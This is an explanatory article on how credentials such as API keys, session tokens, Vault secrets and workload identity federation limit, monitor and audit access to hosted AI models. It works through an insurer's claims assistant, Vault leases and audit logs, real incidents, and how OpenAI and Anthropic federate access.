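# How credential management limits, monitors and audits access to AI systems

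## What credentials do in an AI system

Credential management is the work of creating, storing, restricting, tracking and withdrawing credentials. A credential is anything that proves to a computer system who or what is asking for access, such as a password, a key, a certificate or a token (a piece of data that one system issues and another accepts as proof). A company that rents an AI model from a provider uses a credential to access it. Credentials also give access to the documents that the model reads and the repositories that hold the surrounding code. Inside the company that trained the model, credentials protect the model weights (the numbers learned in training), because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

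A thief with a working credential does not need to break anything, because the system treats the thief as the owner. Badman and Kosinski (2026), in *What is credential management?*, report that IBM's security team X-Force found abuse of valid accounts in 32% of the incidents it handled the year before, and that in 2025 the team saw sellers on the dark web offering over 300,000 ChatGPT logins. They also cite estimates that programs and devices with their own identities outnumber people in modern companies by somewhere between 45 and 92 to one. (They write for IBM, which sells credential management software, and their cost figures are tamer than the warnings around them: $5.07 million for the average breach with stolen credentials, against $4.99 million for the average breach of any kind.)

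### One request, from login to answer

Suppose an insurance company has built an assistant for its claims staff on a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and answers requests over the internet. A claims handler logs in with a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone app or a touch on a physical security key. An identity provider, the service that checks logins for all the company's applications, verifies both and confirms the handler's identity to the assistant.

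The assistant's server issues a session token so that it can recognize the handler on the next click. The token is a random secret that the browser keeps, usually in a cookie, and sends back with each request until the session ends. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers session tokens to repeated logins because people who must log in constantly find workarounds. NIST's *Session Management* requires a secret of at least 64 bits that the browser erases or invalidates at logout.

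The handler asks whether a customer's policy covers a burst pipe. To fetch the policy, the application connects to a database through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and has its own credential. The application then sends the question and the policy to the model provider with an API key, a long string that a program attaches to each request so that a service accepts the request and bills for it. OpenAI tells its customers to load this key on a server and never to put it in browser or app code, where any user could extract it.

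The provider looks up the key, finds the account to bill, checks that account's limits, runs the model and returns the answer. This exchange doesn't identify the claims handler unless the company adds its own identifier. The provider's log holds the company's key and the company's log holds the handler's session, so tracing a strange request to one person requires both logs.

The request also depended on a credential that was not sent with it. The application uses code packages maintained by outsiders, who upload each new version to a public registry with a publishing token. Anyone who holds that token can change code that runs inside the insurer's server, alongside the API key and the database credential.

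### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. The password and second factor authenticate the claims handler, while a separate rule authorizes each action. That rule might let claims staff read policies but not change payouts. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the terms in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* because each corresponds to a different failure. Weak authentication lets an impostor in, while weak authorization lets a genuine user or program do things nobody meant to permit.

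A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits, and scopes are often coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a token with the scope "email.send", which lets its holder send email without restricting the recipient, content or purpose. This matters more with AI agents, programs in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. An agent with a valid token could send a message that no one asked for, and the token would still pass the check. Surapani and colleagues therefore propose that systems treat the model's choice of action as a request that still needs authorization, whatever token the agent holds.

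An access token lets an application use particular services on a person's behalf, and it may stay valid long after that person has logged out. NIST therefore forbids services from treating an access token alone as a sign that the user is present.

### Credentials that work for anyone

An API key is a bearer credential, which means it works for anyone who holds it. If the insurer's server and a stranger's laptop send the same key, the provider cannot tell them apart from the key alone. Ordinary session cookies have the same weakness.

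The alternative ties the credential to a private key that stays on one device. Typically, the service sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the matching public key. Someone who records the exchange can't reuse it, because the next login uses a new number. People can log in this way with passkeys and physical security keys. An emerging browser protocol, device-bound session credentials, does the same for sessions, so a cookie copied to another machine is no longer enough. An intruder who controls the original device can still use the credential from there.

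Many tokens also carry a signature, but it comes from the issuer and prevents a thief from editing the token, for instance to extend its expiry by a year. The thief could still present the token unedited without invalidating the signature. According to the December 2025 draft of the NIST report *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a signed token must include the issuer, the user or program it describes, the service that should accept it (its audience), the times of issue and expiry, and a signature over the whole token.

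Signing also creates a secret more valuable than any single token, the issuer's signing key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe an attack in which foreign actors obtained a key that should have been valid only for a vendor's commercial customers. Faulty checks let the vendor's enterprise and government systems accept tokens forged with it, and the attackers took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. NIST (2026) published its final guidance on protecting identity tokens on September 15, 2026. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the guidance tells services to reject any token that lacks an audience field and bars keys from outside a federally authorized environment from signing tokens inside one. Compliance is voluntary. The guidance applies to the signed tokens that AI agents use, but NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA are still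 working on guidelines for the wider risks of agent access.

Customers of hosted models may have no device-bound option. OpenAI accepts API keys and short-lived tokens, and describes both as bearer credentials. A program obtains a short-lived token by exchanging an identity token from its own platform (workload identity federation). Replacing an API key with these tokens shortens the time a stolen credential is useful, but a thief can use a stolen token as easily as a stolen key until it expires.

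### From issue to revocation

A credential goes through the stages below. Some controls limit what a thief can do with it, some let the owner monitor its use as it happens, and some produce the audit log, a record of what each credential was used for and when, for later checking.

| Stage | What happens | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | An administrator or program creates the credential for a named person or program | Audit: later records lead back to an owner |
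| Store | A secrets vault, a central service, keeps the credential encrypted and hands it out under rules | Limits who can copy it; the vault's log serves audit |
| Scope | The issuer fixes which actions and resources it permits, and for how long | Limits |
| Use | The service checks the credential while software watches for odd patterns | Limits and monitors |
| Log | Each system records the credential's use | Audit, and raw material for monitoring |
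| Rotate | The owner replaces the credential and ends the old one | Limits a theft that nobody has noticed |
| Revoke | The owner makes it stop working before it would expire | Limits, once somebody has noticed |

Scope, expiry and rotation work even if the owner never learns of the theft. Revocation requires someone to detect it, and there are often few ways to do so. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that in many real token compromises, monitoring account activity and reviewing logs were the only ways to discover the compromise. The sign might be a service account that has connected from one data center for months and then connects from another country at three in the morning.

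Monitoring and audit can use the same log, but monitoring requires fast access to entries, while an investigator needs complete entries and assurance that the intruder did not edit them. This is why the draft requires tamper-resistant logs. The final guidance, as Mascellino reports, also forbids writing tokens into logs. An attacker could steal live tokens from a log that contained them. Surapani and colleagues say that a revoked identity should not be deleted. They keep "suspended" and "retired" as separate states so that the record of past actions survives.

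How quickly a credential can be revoked depends on how the service checks it. If the service looks up each credential in a central list, removing the entry is enough. OpenAI says that revoking an API key takes a few seconds, and that most other changes affecting a key's authentication take up to 15 minutes, occasionally longer. A signed token can work without a central list because the receiving service checks the signature and expiry time itself. This makes signed tokens practical at large scale but hard to revoke. Galluzzo and Regenscheid call it extremely complicated, if not technically impossible, to cut off every access token belonging to one compromised user.

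Both the draft and the final version recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour, which limits how long a stolen token can be used. A client that needs access for longer holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Because the refresh token lasts longer, it becomes the main target for theft. When the owner suspects theft, the issuer refuses the next exchange, and the access tokens already issued expire within the hour.

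### How much a thief can spend

For one kind of harm, the bill for stolen model use, a little arithmetic shows what each control is worth. Let the thief spend at rate r. The owner notices after time d and needs a further time v to make the credential stop working. If the account also has a spending cap C, then

loss ≤ the smaller of C and r × (d + v).

Each letter corresponds to a setting or a habit. A rate limit limits r by restricting a project's use of a model over time, as OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* explains. Alerts shorten d if someone reads them. The time v includes the few seconds the provider needs and the much longer time it takes to find out which key leaked and which of the company's own programs will fail without it. Only a cap that blocks further requests counts as C. OpenAI's hard spend limits do this by making further requests fail with an error, while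 its spend alerts send a notification and let traffic continue.

If a stolen credential expires after time T and the thief cannot renew it, the loss is also at most r × T. This limit holds for a thief who copied only an access token from a log, but not for one who also took the refresh token or has broken into the server that requests new tokens, because that thief can keep getting new ones.

This example uses invented numbers. A key leaks on a Friday evening, the owner notices 60 hours later on Monday morning, and revocation takes another hour. If there is a spending cap, it is $2,000. The table shows the largest possible loss if a thief spends $500 an hour and if a thief spends $5,000 an hour.

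| Credential | Loss at $500 an hour | Loss at $5,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Static key, no cap | $30,500 | $305,000 |
| Static key, $2,000 cap | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| One-hour token, no renewal, no cap | $500 | $5,000 |
| One-hour token, thief can renew, no cap | $30,500 | $305,000 |

The slower thief does less damage with the one-hour token than with the capped key, while the faster thief does more; at $2,000 an hour, the loss is the same with either. Of the controls in the table, only the cap limits the loss regardless of the thief's speed, which is a good reason to set one even on short-lived tokens. Quick detection can work as well as a cap. If the thief spends $500 an hour, an owner who notices within two hours and revokes the uncapped key within another hour loses at most $1,500.

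Real caps are less strict than C in the formula. OpenAI's enforcement is not instantaneous, so recorded spending can slightly exceed the cap. Its hard limits are also monthly, so a theft that runs past the end of a month could draw on two months' limits. Honest use counts toward the cap as well, so when the thief exhausts it, the insurer's claims staff lose their assistant too.

An account may have a spending limit even if its owner hasn't set one. OpenAI refuses requests once an organization reaches the usage limit OpenAI assigned it or runs out of prepaid credit. Prepaid credit offers less protection if the account tops up automatically. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one account, warns that someone with a leaked key that has no limit can spend the entire balance, including automatic top-ups.

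The model estimates the cost of metered use only, so it leaves out stolen data. The theft of the 60,000 emails, for example, may have added nothing to anyone's bill. With model weights, the damage is complete once the file is copied, and revoking the token afterwards does not undo it. A file of 1,000 gigabytes (again an invented figure) takes about 17 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second, well within the life of a one-hour token.

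The formula also doesn't cover what one credential gives access to next. In the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in December 2020, the attackers entered through a tampered software product, took over administrator accounts, reached the certificates that sign login assertions, and forged assertions that bypassed multifactor authentication. Revoking the first stolen account would not have undone the later steps. Something similar can happen on a small scale with a model provider's account. According to the OpenAI guide to rate limits, customers use an administrator key to set the limits and create spend alerts, so a thief with that key could probably raise r and lengthen d before spending anything.

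## HashiCorp Vault: storing secrets and issuing temporary ones

The insurer's assistant needs at least two credentials on its server, a database password and an API key. A secrets vault keeps them in one central store. Without it, copies collect in configuration files, deployment scripts and old chat messages, and nobody can list them all when one leaks.

HashiCorp Vault, a widely used product of this kind, runs as a server that programs contact over the network. People can store existing credentials in it, and it can also create temporary ones in other systems, such as a database account that lasts an hour.

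### Encrypted storage and unsealing

Vault treats the disk or database where it keeps its data as untrusted and encrypts everything before writing it there. The encryption layer, called the barrier, is described in HashiCorp's *Architecture*. It uses 256-bit AES, a standard cipher, in a mode that also lets Vault detect altered records when it reads them. Anyone who copies the disk gets only encrypted data, but an attacker who can write to it can still delete everything or put back an older copy. HashiCorp's *Security model* lists this among the attacks Vault doesn't protect against.

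A Vault server starts in a sealed state, which means it cannot read its own data. An encryption key protects the data, a root key encrypts the encryption key, and an unseal key encrypts the root key. Vault stores the first two keys in encrypted form. By default, it splits the unseal key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. The company running the server gives the shares to different people.

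The splitting method is Shamir's secret sharing. To see how it works, take a tiny secret, 7, and do all arithmetic modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Pick two random coefficients (here both happen to be 1) and form the curve f(x) = 7 + x + x². The five shares are f(1) to f(5), which come to 9, 2, 8, 5 and 4. Three points determine a curve of this type, and the secret is its value at zero. For the first three shares, the formula is

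secret = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 27 − 6 + 8 = 29, which leaves a remainder of 7.

Someone with only the first two shares can work out that the secret is 21 + f(3), but doesn't know f(3). Since f(3) could be any number from 0 to 10, so could the secret, which means the two shares reveal nothing about it. Vault uses the same method to split a key that is far too long to guess.

The shares only unseal the server and don't let their holders read any secret, because every later request goes through the ordinary login and permission checks. Three people have to supply their shares whenever a server restarts, so many companies let a cloud key service or a dedicated hardware device unseal Vault automatically. The protection then depends on who can use that service, and Vault stops working properly if the service is unreachable.

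A single operator with root privileges can seal Vault, which makes it discard the root key from memory. HashiCorp suggests this as a quick way to lock the data during an intrusion. Sealing also cuts off every program that needs a new secret.

### From login to lease

A person or program logs in through an auth method, a component that checks the caller's identity with another system. When an employee logs in, Vault can pass the username and password to the company's staff directory, which confirms them and returns the employee's groups. Vault then looks up the policies an administrator has assigned to those groups and returns a client token, which the employee's software sends with every later request. Logging in again produces a second token and leaves the first one valid.

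A policy is a list of paths and the actions that a token may perform on them. Vault arranges everything as paths, much like files in folders, including its own settings. This policy permits one action on one path:

```
path "database/creds/claims-readonly" {
  capabilities = ["read"]
}
```

A token with only this policy can do nothing else of consequence, because Vault denies any request that no policy allows. HashiCorp's *Policies* warns that reading a path of this kind creates a new database account, so the word "read" can mislead an administrator into thinking the policy only permits looking something up.

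Vault can return either stored or dynamic secrets. If the insurer stores an API key from its model provider in Vault, Vault returns that same key to every permitted program that requests it. Vault creates a dynamic secret in the target system only when a program requests one. It then attaches a lease, which records how long the secret will last and whether the program may extend it.

| | Stored secret | Dynamic secret |
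|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | A person or another system, in advance | Vault, on request |
| Who holds it | Every program that has asked for it | The program that asked |
| Lease | None | Always |
| How it ends | Someone replaces it at the service that issued it | Vault deletes it at expiry or on command |

According to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*, Vault requires a lease even for a dynamic secret that is meant to last forever, so that its user has to check in regularly. Vault's store for ordinary secrets sometimes returns a lease duration but issues no lease, and Vault will not withdraw the secret when the time is up.

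### A database password for one hour

Suppose the insurer wants to train a small model on past claims. The training job runs at night and needs to read the PostgreSQL claims database for about an hour.

1. The job starts on the company's computing cluster, which gives it a signed token stating which job it is.
2. The job presents that token to Vault. Vault verifies it, finds the policy shown above and returns a client token.
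3. At 01:00 the job asks to read "database/creds/claims-readonly".
4. Vault connects to the database with an account of its own, creates a new account with a random password, and gives the new account permission to read the claims and nothing more.
5. Vault records a lease of 3,600 seconds, logs the exchange and sends the job the username, password, lease identifier and duration.
6. The job reads the claims. At 02:00 Vault deletes the account.

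If the job is running late at 01:50, it can request more time. A request for 1,800 seconds moves the end to 02:20, not 02:30, because Vault counts from the moment of the request. This also lets a job that finishes early shorten its lease. Vault may grant less time than the job requests, so the job's code must read the new duration in the reply. The job must also keep its own client token valid, because when Vault revokes a token, it also revokes every lease created with that token.

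An administrator who suspects a theft can revoke one lease, or every lease whose identifier starts with a given path. Revoking everything under "database/creds/" would end all the temporary database accounts, including those used by legitimate programs. Vault must be able to reach the database to revoke an account. If the connection is down when a lease expires, the account may outlast the lease. Vault can prevent new logins in that case if it set an expiry time on the account when creating it, because PostgreSQL then enforces that time itself.

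HashiCorp has built a similar demonstration for AI applications, in which employees query a PostgreSQL database in plain language. Each chat session gets its own database account, which expires after five minutes, and the log entries include a session identifier. HashiCorp contrasts this with a shared service account, whose name in a log doesn't identify the user or prompt that led to a query. The company sells the product and says the demonstration isn't ready for production, but the advantage for audit follows from the design, because with a separate account for every session, the database's own log separates the sessions too.

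Vault's temporary passwords have the same limitations as short-lived tokens. A thief who steals the training job's password at 01:20 can copy claims for 40 minutes, until it expires, and one who also steals the client token can request another password from Vault.

### Audit devices

Vault writes its audit log through audit devices, each of which sends entries to a file, a system logging service or a network connection. A new installation has no audit devices, so HashiCorp's *Best practices for audit logging* advises administrators to turn one on immediately after setup so that the log also covers the initial configuration.

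Vault writes one log entry for each request and another for the response, with a shared identifier that links them. The tutorial *HashiCorp Vault* (2026) lists the main fields as the time, the operation, the path, the response status and the token accessor. An accessor is a reference number for a client token. It doesn't grant access to secrets, but an administrator can use it to revoke the token. HashiCorp therefore recommends leaving accessors readable in the log, so that an administrator who spots a strange series of requests can revoke the token used to make them without seeing it.

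To keep usable secrets out of the log, Vault replaces most text values with a keyed hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the value and a secret key. If Vault used an ordinary hash, which anyone can compute, a person who obtained the log could hash a million likely passwords and look for matches. Doing this with a keyed hash requires the key.

An investigator can still search for a known secret, such as a database password that has turned up on a public website. An administrator submits the password to Vault, which returns its fingerprint for a given audit device. The administrator then searches that device's log for the fingerprint. A match shows which token received the password and when. HashiCorp's *How to Determine Hashed Values in Audit Logs* describes the procedure.

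This protection has gaps. HashiCorp's *Audit logging* notes that Vault does not hash numbers or true-or-false values, so a numeric PIN is hashed only if it is entered as text. Vault also leaves request headers unhashed unless an administrator changes the setting. After an audit device is disabled, nobody can compute fingerprints for its old entries, even if someone enables the device again in the same place. A few operations, including unsealing the server and replacing the unseal shares, leave no entry, so a company that wants a record of them has to keep it elsewhere.

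If audit devices are enabled but none can write, Vault refuses the request. A full disk can therefore stop the training job from getting its password. HashiCorp accepts this because otherwise an intruder who broke the logging could take secrets without leaving a record. To reduce the risk of an outage, it recommends enabling at least two devices of different types, with one forwarding entries to a remote system. Vault guarantees only that each entry reaches at least one device, so an investigator needs to combine the logs to get a complete record.

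HashiCorp recommends alerts for when someone creates or uses a root token or changes the audit settings, and for sudden increases in failed logins or denied requests. None of these alerts would catch a thief who uses a valid token to make only the requests its owner normally makes.

### The first credential

A program needs a first credential to log in to the vault, which engineers often call "secret zero". If that credential is a password in a configuration file, the company still has the original problem, because anyone who reads the file can log in and get every secret the program is allowed to access.

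The training job avoided it because the cluster had started the job and could confirm its identity. Large cloud platforms can do the same for the programs they run, and some AI providers accept this kind of proof in exchange for temporary access to their models. This becomes difficult when a company's programs run in several clouds and on its own machines, because each identifies them differently.

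SPIFFE is an open standard that gives programs one form of identity across all of these. Vault gained a SPIFFE login in version 1.21, which became generally available on October 22, 2025, according to HashiCorp's *Vault release notes*. Only the paid Enterprise edition includes the login. A separate service, often SPIRE, runs on the same machine as the program, checks what the program is and issues it a short-lived identity document. The program sends the document to Vault, which verifies the signature and looks up the policies for that identity. Vault cannot perform the initial check itself, according to HashiCorp's *SPIFFE auth method*, so the company has to run a service that does. Since version 2.0, Vault can also issue SPIFFE identities, but only to programs that have already logged in some other way.

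The identity document is either a certificate or a signed bearer token. A program that presents a certificate has to prove that it holds the matching private key. If the program presents a token, Vault checks the token's audience. The certificate gives better protection against theft, but it is awkward to use on some networks because a load balancer in front of Vault may end the encrypted connection before the certificate reaches Vault.

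HashiCorp promotes the feature for AI agents in particular. If a system starts a new agent for each task, SPIRE can give each agent its own identity, and HashiCorp's *Better together* points out that the audit log can then distinguish between them. The log would show which agent obtained a database password, but not what instruction led the agent to request it.

Platform identity removes the stored password, but security then depends on whatever issues the identity and on Vault's rules for matching it. A flaw in Vault's older login for programs on Amazon's cloud could therefore have exposed even a company with no stored passwords. HashiCorp fixed it in the release that introduced the SPIFFE login. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-30* (2025) explains that an attacker might bypass the older login if the permitted role had the same name in several Amazon accounts, or if an administrator had specified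 the role with a wildcard.

### Secrets that have left Vault, and policies that are too wide

Vault can't monitor what a program does with a secret after delivering it. The training job might print the password in an error message, or an intruder on the same machine might read it from memory. HashiCorp's threat model excludes attackers who compromise a program and take its Vault token, which gives them all the access that program had. Vault's audit log would show a normal request from a known program, so the first sign of trouble would have to come from the database's log or the network.

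Short leases and separate accounts limit the damage from a leaked credential. If the leaked credential is a stored secret, its owner has to replace it at the service that issued it, then update Vault. Deleting Vault's copy would only stop programs from fetching the secret there, and anyone who already had it could still use it.

Policies can gradually come to allow too much. An administrator in a hurry might write "database/creds/\*" instead of the exact path, and the asterisk matches anything that follows. The job can then request any type of account that Vault can create in the database, including one that can change or delete claims. The job still works, so nothing prompts anyone to correct the policy. Permissions also accumulate as people and programs acquire more policies. If two policies name the same path, Vault allows everything that either allows, although an explicit "deny" overrides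 both.

One Vault command option prints the permissions an operation needs, so an administrator can grant only those. Policies can also contain a placeholder that Vault fills in with the caller's identity, which lets one rule give every program its own private folder. HashiCorp advises using permanent identifiers in these rules because names can be reused, and a new program with an old name would get access to the old program's secrets. The audit log records the paths each program has used, and an administrator can compare them with the paths its policy allows.

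### Attacks on the store

Storing credentials in one place makes them easier to control, but it also makes that place worth attacking. An early case from the AI industry involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, datasets and small AI applications called Spaces. Developers save the API keys and tokens a Space needs as "secrets" on the platform. Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (May 31, 2024) reported that the company had detected unauthorized access to the Spaces platform and suspected that someone had accessed some of these secrets.

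The notice establishes that there was an intrusion, but not that any particular secret was stolen. It doesn't explain how the intruder got in or report that anyone used a stolen key. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* could not establish how many users the incident affected, and Hugging Face had not answered TechTarget's questions by publication.

Hugging Face revoked the tokens of its own that it found among the exposed secrets, but it advised users to replace any other key or token themselves, since each service controls the keys it has issued. It also abolished tokens that belonged to a whole organization, which it said improved traceability, and began protecting Spaces secrets with a key management service. Adding that service does not show that weak encryption caused the incident, because an intruder who can act as the platform may be able to have the secrets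 decrypted in the normal way.

In August 2025, researchers at the security company Cyata disclosed nine flaws in HashiCorp Vault and five in CyberArk's Conjur, another vault product. Computer Weekly's *Black Hat USA* (2025) reported that all 14 came from errors in the products' logic. Checks accepted things they should have rejected, but the encryption was not broken. The Conjur flaws posed the greater risk of attack by outsiders. SecurityWeek's *Enterprise Secrets Exposed by CyberArk Conjur Vulnerabilities* explained that an attacker with no password or token could combine several of them to run code on the server.

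The most serious Vault flaw also let an attacker run code on the server, the first such flaw reported in the product's ten years. But the attacker needed a privileged account with permission to change the audit settings. According to HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-14* (2025), the flaw affected versions back to 0.8.0 and depended on a particular configuration. Other flaws on Cyata's list weakened Vault's limits on password guessing and its checks of second factors, which might have helped an outsider work toward such an account. Cyata, which sells identity security, has publicized its findings as complete takeovers without credentials. That describes the Conjur attack well, but not the worst Vault flaw.

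Cyata had reported the flaws to both companies in May. CyberArk announced fixes on July 15, and Beardmore (2025) wrote in *Addressing recent vulnerabilities and our commitment to security* that the company knew of no attacks using the flaws. HashiCorp fixed the most serious Vault flaw in version 1.20.1 and restricted what operators can do with audit files. Customers who run their own servers had to install the new versions themselves. Cyata also advised them to limit which machines can reach the vault over the network and to send audit logs to a separate, tamper-resistant system.

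A more recent attack targeted HashiCorp, the company that makes Vault. *HashiCorp CI Compromise* (Bisi, 2026) recounts that the company found malicious activity on December 5, 2026, in the systems that automatically build and test its software, and published a security bulletin two days later. The attackers had taken over automated accounts on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and used them to steal credentials and signing keys from the repositories of Vault and two other products. These build systems are separate from the Vault servers where customers keep their secrets.

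HashiCorp restricted new releases and says that no published release was compromised. However, a researcher who analyzed the attack said the intrusion probably continued beyond GitHub (Otto, 2026, *HashiCorp restricts new software releases after credential theft in its build systems*). The most worrying part of the theft is the signing keys. Customers use HashiCorp's signatures to check that a download is genuine, so a thief with a working key could make a tampered version of Vault pass that check. Until HashiCorp has replaced the keys and customers' systems have stopped trusting the old ones, installing every update automatically is risky.

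## Temporary tokens instead of API keys at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the Vault example, every permitted program received the same API key for the model provider, and the key stayed valid until somebody replaced it. OpenAI and Anthropic now let customers avoid using such a key. A program on a cloud platform or build service can usually get a signed statement of its identity from that service, and the model provider exchanges the statement for an access token that lasts minutes or hours. Both companies call this workload identity federation (WIF), where a workload is any program that runs unattended. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced general availability on June 17, 2026. OpenAI offers WIF for its API and for its coding agent Codex, though the Codex version is a beta that customers must request.

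The training job logged in to Vault in much the same way, but the insurer ran both Vault and the system that confirmed the job's identity. A model provider is a separate company, so the insurer has to tell it which identity system to trust.

### Issuer, rule and service account

An administrator sets up three things at the provider before any program can connect.

The first is a trusted issuer, the platform that signs the identity tokens. Both providers build on OpenID Connect, an open standard in which the issuer also publishes the public keys for checking its signatures. The administrator registers the issuer's address, and the provider fetches the keys. If the provider can't reach the issuer over the internet, as with a private computing cluster, the administrator can upload the public keys instead. The administrator must then upload new ones whenever the issuer changes its signing key.

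An identity token consists mainly of claims, which are named statements about the program, such as the repository its code came from. The next step is a rule that specifies the values certain claims must have and the service account that a matching program may use. Anthropic calls this a federation rule, and OpenAI calls it a service account mapping.

The service account that receives the access exists inside the customer's organization at the provider. At Anthropic, it has no email address, password or console login. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* contrasts it with the company's older type of API key, which is itself a credential rather than an account that has credentials. The service account keeps its name when its tokens expire, so an auditor can tell which program acted under it.

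### A GitHub job asks for access

Suppose the insurer keeps its assistant's code on GitHub. Whenever a developer merges a change into the main branch, GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation system, starts a job that asks the model 200 sample claims questions to check whether its answers have got worse. Until now, the job has authenticated with an API key stored in the repository's settings. With federation, it authenticates as follows.

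1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token and names the audience, here the model provider. GitHub issues tokens only to jobs whose configuration includes permission to request them.
2. GitHub signs a token that describes the job. It expires after about five minutes.
3. The provider's software library, running inside the job, sends the token to the provider along with the identifiers of the rule or issuer and the service account.
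4. The provider checks the signature against GitHub's public keys, then the issuer, audience and expiry, and compares the claims with the rule.
5. If everything matches, the provider returns an access token. The library attaches it to each request and repeats the exchange before it expires.

The identifiers in step 3 are not secret, so security depends on the checks in step 4. Anthropic's *WIF reference* explains that a failed exchange produces the same message whichever check failed, because a more specific message would let an outsider work out the rule by trial and error. The customer's administrators can usually find the reason for a failure in an authentication history.

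These are the main claims in the job's token, with invented names for the company and its repository. Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* and OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* both show tokens of this form.

| Claim | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| iss | GitHub's token service | Who signed the token |
| aud | The model provider's API | Who should accept it |
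| sub | `repo:example-insurer/claims-assistant:ref:refs/heads/main` | The repository and what started the job |
| repository | `example-insurer/claims-assistant` | The repository alone |
| repository_owner | `example-insurer` | The company's GitHub account |
| ref | `refs/heads/main` | The branch |
| workflow_ref | `example-insurer/claims-assistant/.github/workflows/test.yml@refs/heads/main` | The file that defines the job, and its branch |

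### A narrow rule and a careless one

The insurer wants to admit jobs from the main branch of one repository. In Anthropic's terms, the rule needs these settings, besides the audience:

```
subject_prefix:    repo:example-insurer/claims-assistant:ref:refs/heads/main
repository_owner:  example-insurer
scope:             workspace:inference
token lifetime:    600 seconds
```

Despite its name, the first field requires an exact match unless it ends in an asterisk. The careless rule leaves it out and keeps only the owner:

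```
repository_owner:  example-insurer
```

Every repository under that name belongs to the company, so this looks safe. The table shows which jobs each rule allows, including an intermediate rule whose first field ends with `claims-assistant:*`.

| Job | Exact branch | Whole repository | Owner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge into the main branch of the assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change to an experimental branch of the assistant | No | Yes | Yes |
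| Test of a proposed change (a pull request) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any job in the company's other repositories | No | No | Yes |
| Job in a stranger's repository | No | No | No |

If the insurer has 300 repositories, the careless rule lets anyone who can edit an automated job in any of them, including the abandoned prototype whose changes nobody reviews, run models at the company's expense. OpenAI advises against trusting the owner alone unless every repository should be able to obtain tokens, and against admitting pull requests from untrusted forks (copies of a repository that outsiders control), since these may run an attacker's code.

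An even looser rule could admit jobs from other GitHub customers. GitHub signs every customer's tokens under the same issuer name, so those jobs also have a valid signature, issuer and expiry. They can also have the right audience, because each job chooses its own. Anthropic refuses to save a rule that checks nothing beyond the audience. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention such a refusal. Anthropic's *token reference* includes a similar warning for customers whose own systems receive tokens from the company's Claude Tag agents. All organizations that use those agents share one issuer, and only the subject or the tenant claim identifies the organization.

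Asterisks need the same care as in Vault's policies. At both providers, `repo:example-insurer*` would also match an account called `example-insurer-labs`, which a stranger could register. Adding a slash before the asterisk, as in `repo:example-insurer/*`, prevents this.

Even the exact rule admits every job on the main branch, including jobs added later for other purposes. OpenAI therefore recommends matching `workflow_ref`, so that only jobs defined in a specific file qualify. Anthropic suggests tying deployment jobs to a GitHub environment, a named target such as "production" for which GitHub can require a reviewer's approval.

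### How the two services differ

Both providers support the large cloud platforms, GitHub Actions, Kubernetes clusters and SPIFFE identities. Anthropic also accepts any other issuer that follows the OpenID Connect standard. For its API, OpenAI accepts only the platforms in its setup guides, which include Oracle's cloud, but it also lets programs identify themselves with a certificate.

| | OpenAI API | Anthropic |
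|---|---|---|
| Longest access token | One hour | 24 hours; one hour unless the administrator changes it |
| Further limit on its life | Ends no later than the identity token | At most twice the identity token's remaining life |
| From a new five-minute GitHub token | About 5 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Reuse of an identity token | No check described | Refused by default if the token has a unique identifier |
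| Scopes | Individual permissions, such as making model requests; no administration | Four broad scopes, one of them for administration |
| Stopping new tokens | Disable or delete the mapping | Archive the rule |

The lifetimes follow from the rules in OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* and Anthropic's guide. Anthropic's maximum is 24 hours, but by default an access token can't last longer than two hours, whatever the rule permits, because Anthropic only accepts identity tokens with a total life of up to one hour unless an administrator raises that limit.

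Anthropic's default scope gives a federated program the same access as an API key for the same workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account). That includes uploaded files and the agents that Anthropic hosts for the customer. The insurer's test job only sends questions to the model, so the narrower "workspace:inference" scope is enough. Anthropic offers no finer scopes, such as one for reading files without writing them. OpenAI's permissions are finer but optional, and if the administrator leaves them blank, the token can do everything the service account can.

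Neither company describes a way to revoke a single token. Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule* states that archiving a rule stops new exchanges immediately, while tokens already issued stay valid until they expire. If an administrator chose 24-hour tokens to avoid interruptions, a token could therefore keep working for up to 24 hours after the rule is archived. OpenAI applies its usual checks on the project, the service account and the caller's network address to every request made with a token, so deleting the service account would probably stop its unexpired tokens from working, although OpenAI doesn't promise this.

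OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in their logs than in how they exchange tokens. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes a record of administrative activity, and the event types in OpenAI's *Audit Logs* include creating, changing and deleting identity providers and mappings. An investigator could use these events to find out who loosened a rule and when. The June 2026 list of event types has none for a token exchange, so the log would not show which jobs used the loosened rule. OpenAI advises customers to review exchange errors and unusual access, but its federation guide doesn't say where successful exchanges appear.

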